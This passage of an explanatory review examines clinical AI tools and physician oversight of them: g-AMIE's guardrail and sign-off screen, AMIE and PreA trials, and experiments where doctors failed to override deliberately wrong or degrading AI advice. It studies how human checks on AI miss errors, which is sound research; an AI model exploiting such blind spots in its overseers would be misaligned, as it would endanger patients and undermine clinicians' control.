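| Chart summaries | Summary of a patient's record | Optional; doctors used 14.2% | 1.2 seconds saved per encounter | Task load and burnout fell |
| Stanford drafts | Summary of a hospital stay | Optional | 2.9 minutes saved, not significant | Burnout may have fallen; it rose for two of ten doctors |
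| Edits to draft messages | Replies to patients | Doctors could edit the drafts | Scheduling edits took the most time in total | None reported |

Trials usually compare all clinicians who were offered a tool, including those who never opened it, with those who weren't. This is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, because its own doctors will sometimes ignore it too. It is much less helpful for measuring the tool's effect when someone uses it.

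If an AI saves ten minutes each time a doctor opens it, but doctors open it for only one patient in ten, it saves an average of one minute per patient. A second AI that saves one minute on every patient has the same average. A hospital with the first AI should try to get doctors to open it more often, perhaps by making it easier to find. That wouldn't help with the second, because doctors already use it for every patient.

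If the whole average saving of 1.2 seconds came from the 14.2% of chart summaries that doctors used, each of those saved about 8.5 seconds (1.2 ÷ 0.142). The saving therefore seems small even when doctors used the summary. But this division also multiplies any uncertainty in the average by about seven. If the true average could be ten seconds higher or lower, the saving per summary used could be more than a minute higher or lower.

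Low use also makes a real benefit harder to detect. If doctors use a tool for one patient in seven, its average benefit across all patients is diluted sevenfold. The number of patients a trial needs rises with the square of that dilution, so it would need about 50 times as many as if doctors used the tool for everyone. SHAKED's evaluation had 1,138 patients and falling use, so its finding of equal lengths of stay is weak evidence that the tool can't help. The finding is still good evidence that installing the tool did not speed up that department within four weeks.

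Comparing patients for whom doctors used the AI with those for whom they didn't can be misleading, because doctors choose when to use it. If they open an AI summary mainly for long, complicated charts, those visits will take longer than the others, and the AI will appear to waste time even if it saves ten minutes on each. SHAKED might appear to save time even if it doesn't, because doctors opened it more often early in their shifts, when they were fresh and perhaps faster anyway.

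The calculation for the chart summaries also treats a summary as having no effect unless someone uses it, but a summary that isn't counted as used may still add to a doctor's work or ease it. A doctor who glances at a summary, doubts it and goes back to the chart loses a few seconds, and the software may not count this as use. Another doctor may feel calmer all day knowing a summary is available, which would lower her task load but not the time she spends working.

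Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem of low use by requiring clinicians to use AICare. But those clinicians had an hour set aside and a researcher in the room, so we can't tell from the results whether they would open AICare at the end of a night shift. SHAKED's doctors mostly stopped opening their tool.

MARS-ED is easier to interpret because the doctors saw the score and almost never changed their plans, so more use would not have helped. For tools that doctors don't open, researchers could make the AI's output open automatically for a randomly chosen group of patients and keep it behind a button for the rest. If visits were shorter with automatic opening, low use had been hiding a benefit, whereas longer visits would mean that doctors had saved time by ignoring the tool.

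## Does it save work if the AI interviews the patient first?

An AI that interviews patients takes over part of the consultation, so it could save a doctor more time than a tool that only comments on her notes. The best evidence that it saves time comes from a large Chinese trial, in which specialists still saw every patient but finished about a minute sooner. Google has tested a more ambitious design, in which the doctor reads the AI's interview and may never speak to the patient, but so far only with actors playing the patients.

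### How g-AMIE works

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guardrailed" version, g-AMIE, which may question patients but may not give them individual medical advice. Such advice means a diagnosis of the patient's problem, or a recommendation of a test, treatment, referral or change of habits for that patient. Only a physician can authorise it.

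The patient types to g-AMIE in a chat window, and the case goes through five steps:

1. g-AMIE asks about the main problem, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history, until it has enough information to list possible diagnoses.
2. It asks more specific questions to distinguish between those diagnoses, without telling the patient what they are.
3. It summarises what the patient has said, asks for corrections, invites questions and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
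4. It drafts a medical note and a message giving the patient a probable diagnosis and the next steps.
5. A physician reads and edits these drafts, then either authorises the message or requests a follow-up consultation.

A second program checks each of g-AMIE's replies for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary before the patient sees it. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but did not discuss specific possibilities. A real patient left with that question overnight might well phone the clinic before the physician opened the case.

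The physician works on a review screen that Google calls the "clinician cockpit". Ten outpatient physicians helped design it. The patient's main complaint is at the top, with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The note has the four parts that doctors learn in training: what the patient reports, measurements and test results, possible diagnoses with reasons, and a plan. The physician can edit everything except the transcript. Below the message, she chooses whether to send it or arrange a follow-up consultation.

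Because the oversight is asynchronous, the physician can review several cases together when she has a free hour. All ten physicians who helped with the design wanted access to the transcript so they could see how the AI reached its conclusions.

### Sixty simulated cases

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. An actor played each patient in three interviews, with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. The human interviewers had to follow g-AMIE's rules, so they typed their questions, withheld advice, and then wrote a note and a message.

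Twenty more experienced physicians reviewed the cases on the new screen without knowing who or what had done the interview. Other physicians then judged the results, but an AI scored the accuracy of the diagnoses.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that avoided individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning signs that the interviewer asked about | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
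| Cases with the correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Messages the reviewer authorised, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Messages the reviewer saw no clinically significant reason to edit | 55.0% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Cases with good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Google's reviewers authorised g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases, whereas every doctor who tried the sign-off design in the Shared CAIRE simulations insisted on seeing the patient. Google's reviewers had better material, since most of the Shared CAIRE cases included deliberately flawed advice. They also had only two options. Some said in interviews that they had wanted to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers might have decided differently if the screen had offered those choices.

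The independent physicians considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, but that was more than the 40% and 28.3% in the two human groups. In another 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately.

Across the three groups, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they read, and they changed the plan most often. They added tests or advice to seek more urgent care, removed invented details and shortened g-AMIE's long explanations. In one note, g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. To catch an error like that, a reviewer has to compare the note with the transcript, which takes much longer than reading the note alone.

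The physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in only 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases and made them worse in 21.7%, though they did improve the advice on follow-up. Many of g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, which left more room to make them worse than to make them better. The reviewers and judges may also have had different aims, since a physician who shortens a note for a busy colleague may remove something a judge wanted to see.

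### Does sign-off really take 40% less time?

Vedadi and colleagues estimate that reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than conducting a full text consultation. But their figure for consultation time comes from an earlier study of AMIE. They did not randomly assign physicians to review some patients and consult with others, so differences between the two studies could explain part of the gap.

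The consultations in the earlier study were also typed, and most people talk faster than they type. Suppose a typed consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 12. A physician who could see the same patient in 12 minutes by talking would save no time by reviewing instead, and a GP with ten-minute appointments would lose two minutes on every patient.

As with Shared CAIRE's sign-off design, calling patients back reduces the saving further. With the same invented times, and assuming that a follow-up takes as long as an ordinary typed consultation:

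| Patients the physician calls back | Average physician time per patient | Change from a 20-minute consultation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 minutes | 40% less |
| 4 in 60, as in the simulation | 13.3 minutes | 33% less |
| 2 in 5 | 20 minutes | No change |
| All | 32 minutes | 60% more |

A follow-up might be shorter than this because the physician already has the history. But some patients will have questions about the message, which they could have asked immediately in an ordinary consultation. The simulation didn't let patients reply, so we don't know how many calls and emails the messages would have led to.

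Comparing g-AMIE with the human interviewers is not much help in judging the time saved. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the human interviewers' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer. The AI does save the time of the nurse practitioner or junior physician who would otherwise conduct the interview, which matters to a clinic that already divides the work this way. But most patients in an ordinary clinic aren't interviewed by one clinician whose work another then approves.

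Nobody had trained the human interviewers for this arrangement either. Physicians normally explain their thinking as they go, but here they had to keep it to themselves. In *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Google's own summary of the research, Stutz and Harris (2025) warn that the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly. One can reasonably conclude that g-AMIE is good at preparing cases for review, but not that it would outperform the same clinicians working in their usual way.

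### Why reviewers found the work tiring

After the simulation, seven of the reviewing physicians filled in a modified NASA-TLX questionnaire and gave interviews. Both covered three tasks: reading the transcript, editing the note and message, and deciding whether to send the message. The physicians described the editing as mentally demanding, often because they were writing for several readers at once. The patient needs plain language, the next doctor needs clinical detail, and billing staff need particular information.

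Some of this effort should be easy to remove. g-AMIE put the patient's whole story in one long paragraph, which the physicians disliked, and they asked for bullet points instead. They also wanted the screen to show whether the patient was in a family practice or an emergency department, because the setting affects what the note should contain.

However, the questionnaire covered only the review tasks, so it did not measure whether reviewing was more or less tiring than seeing the patient. A physician might find editing hard work and still prefer it to another 20-minute consultation. Reviewers rated their experience overseeing g-AMIE as fair or better in 80% of cases, and those interviewed thought it could be useful for follow-up visits and minor urgent problems, where getting to know the patient matters less. They still wanted to check certain warning signs and physical findings themselves.

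Better drafts may not reduce the work much if the physician has to verify everything. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a small test in which three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 patients. The AI didn't interview the patients, but the physicians' task was similar to reviewing a draft based on an AI interview. They changed an average of only 8.3% of each draft but reported no significant time savings over writing the reports themselves, and one thought the drafts made the work slower. Because they were responsible for the reports, they had to check the parts they left alone as carefully as the parts they changed.

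### AMIE with real patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AMIE that Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center ran at a large primary care practice in Boston from April to November 2025. The trial recruited 100 adults who had booked an urgent but non-emergency appointment about a single problem. Each patient typed to AMIE on a computer up to five days before the appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to raise with their doctor.

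The doctor had the transcript and a summary to read before seeing the patient as usual. This was therefore close to Shared CAIRE's "quality" model.

Another physician watched each chat live on a video call, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or became distressed. Supervisors never had to stop a chat, but on three occasions they clarified or corrected something. They also helped patients log in and share their screens, and talked with them after the chat. The study therefore needed two physicians for each patient instead of one. A clinic that used AMIE routinely could hardly keep assigning a second physician to every chat, but without live supervision it would need another way to catch mistakes.

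#### Did the summary help?

Doctors returned questionnaires for 60 of the 98 visits that took place. For 16 of the 60, they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. For the other 44, they found preparing with AMIE helpful in 33 (75%) and somewhat unhelpful in four. They thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57% of these 44 visits.

The 75% figure leaves out many of the 98 visits. Doctors reported that AMIE was helpful in 33 of the 98, or about a third. The true share may well be higher, since some doctors didn't return a questionnaire, but a summary that arrives too late to read can't save any time.

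In interviews, ten of the doctors said they spent less of the visit gathering facts and more of it checking them and discussing what to do. Patients arrived with their thoughts in order, which made the conversation easier. The doctors compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. The comparison is favorable, but doctors normally check what a third-year student tells them.

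Some doctors found the process inefficient because the summary arrived by email at a different time from when they usually prepared for their clinics, so they reviewed the same patient more than once. Brodeur and colleagues expect that connecting AMIE to the clinic's electronic records would make delivery smoother, which seems likely to solve this problem.

#### Nobody timed the doctors

Brodeur and colleagues asked patients how efficient their visit seemed, but do not report how long doctors spent preparing for visits or seeing patients. The study also had no comparison group. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in Google's summary, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, that the study cannot support numerical claims about AMIE's benefits over usual practice.

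The patients may also have been easier than average to interview by computer. They had to speak English as their main language and own a laptop or desktop computer, and the study excluded pregnant women and people seeking help with their mental health. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but about half of the participants were under 50. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer chats because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe. Doctors also take longest to collect these patients' histories, so AMIE could save the most time with them if they can finish the interview.

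The results also suggest what a doctor might miss by signing off a plan without seeing the patient. AMIE's top diagnosis matched the final one in 56% of cases, and its full list of up to seven possibilities included it in 90%. Independent physicians judged its treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. AMIE could not examine patients or read their medical records. A doctor working only from its transcript would also have no examination findings to narrow the list, and might order tests that a look at the patient's throat would have made unnecessary.

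### A trial that did measure doctors' time

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured time, which the Boston study did not. The trial tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two busy hospitals in western China, where patients often go to a specialist without seeing a family doctor first.

Patients in the PreA groups spent about three and a half minutes answering the chatbot's questions on a phone. The chatbot then produced a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read immediately before seeing them. For the comparison group, the specialist received only each patient's age and sex.

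| Average minutes of the specialist's time | With PreA | Without PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 4.41 |
| Total | 3.39 | 4.48 |

PreA saved the specialist about 65 seconds per patient, roughly a quarter of their time, once the extra reading is subtracted. In a clinic of 25 patients, that is 27 minutes. The consultations were just as short when patients used the chatbot alone as when an assistant helped them, so the hospital would not need to pay someone to sit with each patient.

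The time saved depended on specialists reading the report quickly, which they did in about 15 seconds. If they had spent two minutes on a transcript, the whole process would have taken longer than seeing the patient without PreA. They also read the report just before the consultation, so unlike some of the Boston doctors, they didn't have to remember it from an earlier review.

The time PreA would save in a longer appointment is hard to predict. A 29% reduction in a 15-minute consultation would save more than four minutes. But if the chatbot only replaces a few opening questions, the saving might be about a minute, which a doctor would barely notice.

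Specialists who took part in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues who didn't. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to the two groups, so the participants may have been faster workers anyway. If PreA did cause the difference, some of the time it saved went into seeing more patients. This may be why only 54% of the specialists thought it reduced their workload, even though consultations were clearly shorter.

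In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, Basu (2026) points out that PreA also moved some of the work to patients. Patients who used it spent more than six and a half minutes on the chat and consultation together, compared with less than four and a half for those who only saw the specialist. Most patients probably wouldn't object if they were sitting in a waiting room anyway, and those who used PreA found it easier to communicate with the specialist. But patients who read poorly or feel very ill may find the chat difficult.

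Basu is more concerned that the trial did not check whether the specialists' diagnoses were correct or whether patients came back. If a rushed consultation leads to a second one, the specialist loses the time she saved. At these consultation lengths, though, PreA would stop saving time only if it caused roughly one extra visit for every three patients. Missed diagnoses are a greater worry, because even one could be far more serious than lost time.

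### Services that already use AI interviews

Several companies already combine an AI interview with a clinician's approval, but they use doctors in different ways. K Health, an American online clinic, uses a chatbot to interview patients and suggest diagnoses and treatments. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a clinician then reviews the transcript and talks with the patient, and nobody receives a prescription without a physician's review. The clinician may have fewer questions to ask, but still has to conduct a consultation.

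A general practitioner has to supervise Mo, a chat program from the health company Alan, throughout the conversation. The doctor has to rate each reply within 15 minutes, can edit it or take over, and at the end reads the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. This could easily interrupt a doctor ten times for one patient. Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Medical AI*, tested Mo in a randomised experiment with 926 cases over three weeks, and Mo handled 298 of them from start to finish. Vedadi and colleagues argue that services like this can grow only as fast as they can find doctors to supervise them.

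Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area* describes how Akido Labs, an American company, uses a program called ScopeAI. A medical assistant or community health worker meets the patient and follows ScopeAI's prompts. The program then drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan, and a licensed clinician reviews and approves every recommendation. One clinician can oversee a team of assistants.

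Web Summit's *Solving humanity's healthcare crisis means turning to AI*, a summary of a talk by the company, reports that each doctor can handle four times as many patients a day. This is the company's own figure, not the result of a trial. The summary also mentions 45-minute visits, which suggests that much of the work has moved to the assistants who conduct them. Suppose a doctor who used to see 16 patients in an eight-hour day now approves plans for 64. She has seven and a half minutes for each, and the visits take 48 hours in total, so the clinic needs at least six assistants working eight-hour days. That may be an excellent arrangement where doctors are scarce and assistants are easier to hire, but it doesn't reduce the clinic's total work.

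It also leaves the doctor little time for problems. If she needed 20 minutes with just one patient in eight, those conversations would take 160 minutes of her day, leaving her about five minutes to review each of the 64 plans. Akido is nevertheless expanding quickly. MedTech Spectrum's *Akido Builds AI-Native Health System Across 100 US Clinics* reports that the company plans to offer ScopeAI to about one million patients.

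AI interviews may suit small, repeated decisions better than new problems. UpDoc looks after people with chronic diseases between appointments, and Stanford Health Care and the Cleveland Clinic are among the first to deploy its system. UpDoc's chief executive describes automating medication changes and follow-up tests under a physician's oversight in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* If the lorry driver started insulin, for example, someone would have to adjust his dose repeatedly over the following weeks. His doctor already knows him and has agreed on a treatment, so she might be comfortable approving a small change without another appointment.

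To compare these services properly, hospitals would need to know how often doctors approve, edit or reject the AI's plans, and how long they spend on each one. An experiment in Chinese outpatient clinics may provide some of this information. According to its registration, *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (AEA RCT Registry), some doctors will receive only a summary of the AI's interview, while others will also receive a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan that they can accept, change or ignore. A third group will work as usual. The researchers will measure the length of consultations and the number of patients each doctor sees, which should show whether adding a recommendation to the summary increases or reduces the time saved.

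## Do clinicians override the AI when they should?

Every design described so far relies on a clinician to notice when the AI is wrong. In experiments where researchers knew the right answer, clinicians followed most of the good advice, but often also followed between a quarter and a half of the bad advice. Asking clinicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's advice, probably the most popular remedy, has not reliably helped.

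### Four possible outcomes

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the clinician can accept or override it, so there are four possible outcomes. Accepting wrong advice is the most dangerous. It can happen through automation bias, or through algorithmic deference, when the clinician knows better but accepts the advice to avoid blame. Overriding right advice is also a mistake, and the clinician has to spend time making another plan.

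The override rate counts good and bad overrides together. Suppose three doctors receive the same 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and each doctor overrides 20 of the 100. For simplicity, assume that overriding wrong advice always leads to the right decision and overriding right advice always leads to a wrong one.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 80 | 64 | 60 |
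| Accepts wrong advice | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Overrides right advice | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Overrides wrong advice | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Right decisions | 100 | 68 | 60 |

Doctor A is perfect, and Doctor C would do better by never overriding anything. Doctor B's figures are what we would expect from overriding one recommendation in five at random. A hospital that looked only at the override rate could not tell the three doctors apart.

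Two other figures are much more useful: the share of wrong advice a doctor overrides and the share of right advice she accepts. Her overrides improve on the AI's own accuracy only if she corrects more wrong recommendations than she rejects right ones. This gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right 80 times in 100 and she catches half its errors, she gains ten right decisions, so she is still more accurate than the AI if she rejects fewer than ten of the 80 right recommendations. If the AI is right 95 times in 100, catching half its errors gains her only two or three decisions, and rejecting 3% of the right advice cancels that gain.

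A doctor can correctly reject the AI's diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one, so even the share of wrong advice she overrides may overstate how often she corrects the AI's errors.

### When nobody knows the right answer

For many treatments, nobody can tell whether a clinician was right to override the AI. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, published in 2023, examined how 24 intensive-care clinicians used AI recommendations for sepsis. The AI had learned from old patient records how much fluid and how much blood-pressure-raising medication to give. The researchers chose cases in which it disagreed with what most clinicians had done, and nobody could find out which treatment would have been better for those patients.

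The clinicians responded in four ways. Seven ignored the AI in every decision. Twelve negotiated, accepting parts of a recommendation and changing or postponing the rest. Three considered each recommendation and then followed it completely or not at all, and two relied on the AI for at least part of every decision. A clinician who ignored bad advice may have treated patients better than one who negotiated with it, but the study could not show this.

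Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its recommendation, and in 33% when they didn't. They would therefore probably have made most of the matching choices without seeing the recommendation. Software that counts every match as an accepted recommendation will exaggerate the AI's influence.

The paper also cites earlier experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed AI advice, good or bad, while novices relied too much on bad advice. If this is generally true, a hospital would have to encourage senior doctors to consider the AI's advice and junior doctors to question it, and it may have to do both with the same interface.

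### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

Diagnosis is easier to study because researchers can often establish the right answer. People were accepting wrong computer advice long before current AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites 2004 research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect computer advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI getting steadily worse. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

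The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its answers so that it was correct on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before listening to each sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

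Participants classified 81% of the first ten sounds correctly. They would have scored 90% by accepting every AI recommendation, so overall their overrides reduced their accuracy while the AI was working well.

Participants answered correctly on about 58% of the last ten heart sounds. The AI was wrong on all ten and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer was an override, and participants accepted wrong advice the other 42% of the time. They had an extra clue on these ten, because the picture of each heart sound on the screen didn't match the recording.

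The participants who classified sounds before seeing the AI's answer were no worse at this unaided task by the end. They did worse only after seeing the AI's answer, when some of them switched from a correct classification to a wrong one. Their confidence in their own first answers had clearly dropped by the third block of ten sounds, whereas their trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the software.

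Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned on their own that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

A hospital might have noticed the problem sooner by counting overrides. Participants' scores imply that they overrode at most 29% of the AI's answers in the first block, but they overrode 58% in the last. The rate at least doubled, even though most of those overriding the AI hadn't realised that anything was wrong. A single override rate is a poor measure of quality, but a sudden rise is a good reason to check the software. Schlicker and colleagues likewise expect hospitals and developers to be better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once.

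The experiment was artificial in several ways. Few real systems would go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and nearly half of the participants had no professional experience. Participants also had no patient to examine. A doctor who hears nothing unusual but sees that the patient is breathless and has swollen ankles has good reason to distrust a "normal" result from the AI. But she may also be tired and running late, unlike the participants, who worked in a quiet room.

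### Does it help to form a view first?

Asking for the clinician's answer before showing the AI's is a "cognitive forcing" technique, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help participants catch the AI's mistakes, but overall the two groups did about equally well. In the last block, those who classified the sounds first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Scores varied so much within each group that this gap could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm. There was also no sign that doing so protected participants from the AI's mistakes.

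Everett and colleagues compared the same two orders with an AI that was usually right. Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Graders scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Doctor without AI | Doctor first, then AI | AI first, then doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
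| Average time per case | Not reported | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |

The scores without AI come from the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's response. The AI alone averaged 87%. Doctors scored significantly higher with the AI than without it, whether they saw its response first or answered on their own first. The three-point difference between these two groups was not significant, but doctors who saw the AI's response first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would matter most to a patient.

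Answering first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference could have been due to chance. Six doctors in that group had not followed the instructions in every case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answer. When Everett and colleagues excluded them, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

One group of doctors answered twice, which shows how the AI changed their decisions. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, so the AI led some doctors to a worse answer but helped more than four times as often.

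Everett and colleagues thought that doctors who saw the AI's answer first might anchor on it, but they measured only whether the AI anchored on the doctor's answer. Besides repeating the doctor's diagnoses, the AI included all of the doctor's next steps in 52% of sampled cases when the doctor went first, compared with 24% when the AI went first. The doctor's answer could not have influenced the AI in the heart-sound study, because the researchers had fixed the AI's answers in advance.

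Neither study found a clear benefit from forming a view before seeing the AI's advice. Their results differ on whether the advice helps at all, and the main reason is surely the AI's accuracy. A doctor who would score 75% alone does better by leaning towards an AI that scores 87%, but worse by leaning towards one that is always wrong.

The advice also differed in how easily a doctor could check it. The heart-sound AI gave one word, "normal" or "abnormal", and a participant who disagreed could only play the recording again. Everett and colleagues' AI explained its diagnoses, compared them with the doctor's and answered questions. When it said that a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F had a fever, one doctor pointed out the error and the AI corrected itself. The doctor could check this in the case notes, but it is much harder to confirm whether a recording contains a faint heart murmur.

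Schlicker and colleagues think that asking for the clinician's view first could still help preserve diagnostic skills, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch mistakes?

An explanation should let a doctor see where the AI went wrong, but whether it does seems to depend on its format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

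| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the AI's first choice was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists who gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists who gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Gain in accuracy over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Average length of the advice | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |

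The ranges show how acceptance varied with whether the AI's explanation was itself correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

Radiologists who received the AI's step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong advice less often than those who received the list, but about as often as those who received the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise and reject the AI's errors, but it does not seem to have made radiologists any better at this than the short answer did. Its advantage over the short answer must have come mostly from the AI's correct advice. The AI was right about one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists were more willing to accept its right answers. The advantage remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the AI's accuracy.

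The list may have been misleading because it looked complete. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had many growths in her liver and a mass behind an eye that had been blind for years. She had melanoma that had started in the eye. The AI listed five diagnoses, beginning with "metastatic carcinoma", another kind of cancer that had spread. None of the five was melanoma, so a radiologist choosing carefully among them would still have been wrong.

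The figures for wrong advice need some caution, because the AI made different mistakes in each format. The list may have been wrong about cases where radiologists would have made the same mistake without it. The study counted any matching diagnosis as following the AI, whether or not the AI had influenced the radiologist.

Explanations can also help some doctors and mislead others. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's prediction alone and then with an explanation too. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In the sepsis study, clinicians found the AI more useful when it gave explanations, but the explanations did not noticeably change how often they agreed with it.

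A doctor also has to notice when the explanation contains an error. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements GPT-4o made up in simulated cases. They did no better when the stakes were higher. Ashoo, an emergency physician who is sceptical on this subject, adds that the AI writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, so the explanation may sound plausible without showing how the AI reached its conclusion.

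### Confidence scores and traffic lights

A confidence score tells clinicians how likely the AI's answer is to be right, so they can spend their time on the doubtful ones. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) report that overrides fell from 87.64% to 33.29% with a system that combined confidence with other measures. This large drop appears to support the idea.

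In this study, a formula, not a clinician, decided whether each AI diagnosis counted as accepted or overridden. The researchers had an AI diagnose 6,689 heart and circulation cases from old hospital records. The formula scored each diagnosis on the AI's rating of its own confidence, the diagnosis's similarity to the one already in the record, and the length of the AI's answer. Diagnoses that scored below a threshold counted as overridden.

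For diagnoses that the AI rated as moderately well explained, the formula was:

score = (0.6 × confidence) + (0.3 × similarity) + (0.1 × length)

Suppose a diagnosis scores 0.8 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity and 1 for length. Its weighted total is 0.48 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.67, which is above the threshold of 0.65, so the formula accepts it. With a threshold of 0.70, the formula would override the same diagnosis. Yu and colleagues reduced the override rate by adjusting the formula and the AI's settings until fewer diagnoses fell below the threshold.

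The fall therefore isn't evidence that clinicians made better decisions or that they trust a confident AI, because a formula, rather than clinicians, produced the overrides. The formula overrode 99.3% of diagnoses with confidence below 80% and only 1.7% of those with confidence of 90% or more, but confidence was a large part of the score, so this pattern was almost inevitable. A doctor seeing a new patient could not use the formula, because it needs a recorded diagnosis for comparison. Yu and colleagues plan to compare their results with real physicians' overrides, which would be a much better test.

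The evidence for a simple warning light is better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without such a warning. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. The warned group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical tests and, for each case, a percentage and a red, amber or green light. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than the other group's, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

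Three other AI models produced the ratings, rather than ChatGPT itself. This probably matters, because an AI may express as much confidence in a wrong answer as in a right one. A colour is also easier to act on than the bare percentages that clinicians rejected in Rahdari and colleagues' interviews. The general accuracy figure may have contributed less, since participants in the heart-sound study also had one, and it may have led them to trust an AI that was failing.

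The test was probably easier than real life because the researchers had planted the errors, so other AI models working from the same case had a good chance of disagreeing with them. If all the models make the same mistake because they learned from similar material, the light will be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

### Training

Doctors trained to use AI can still accept its wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

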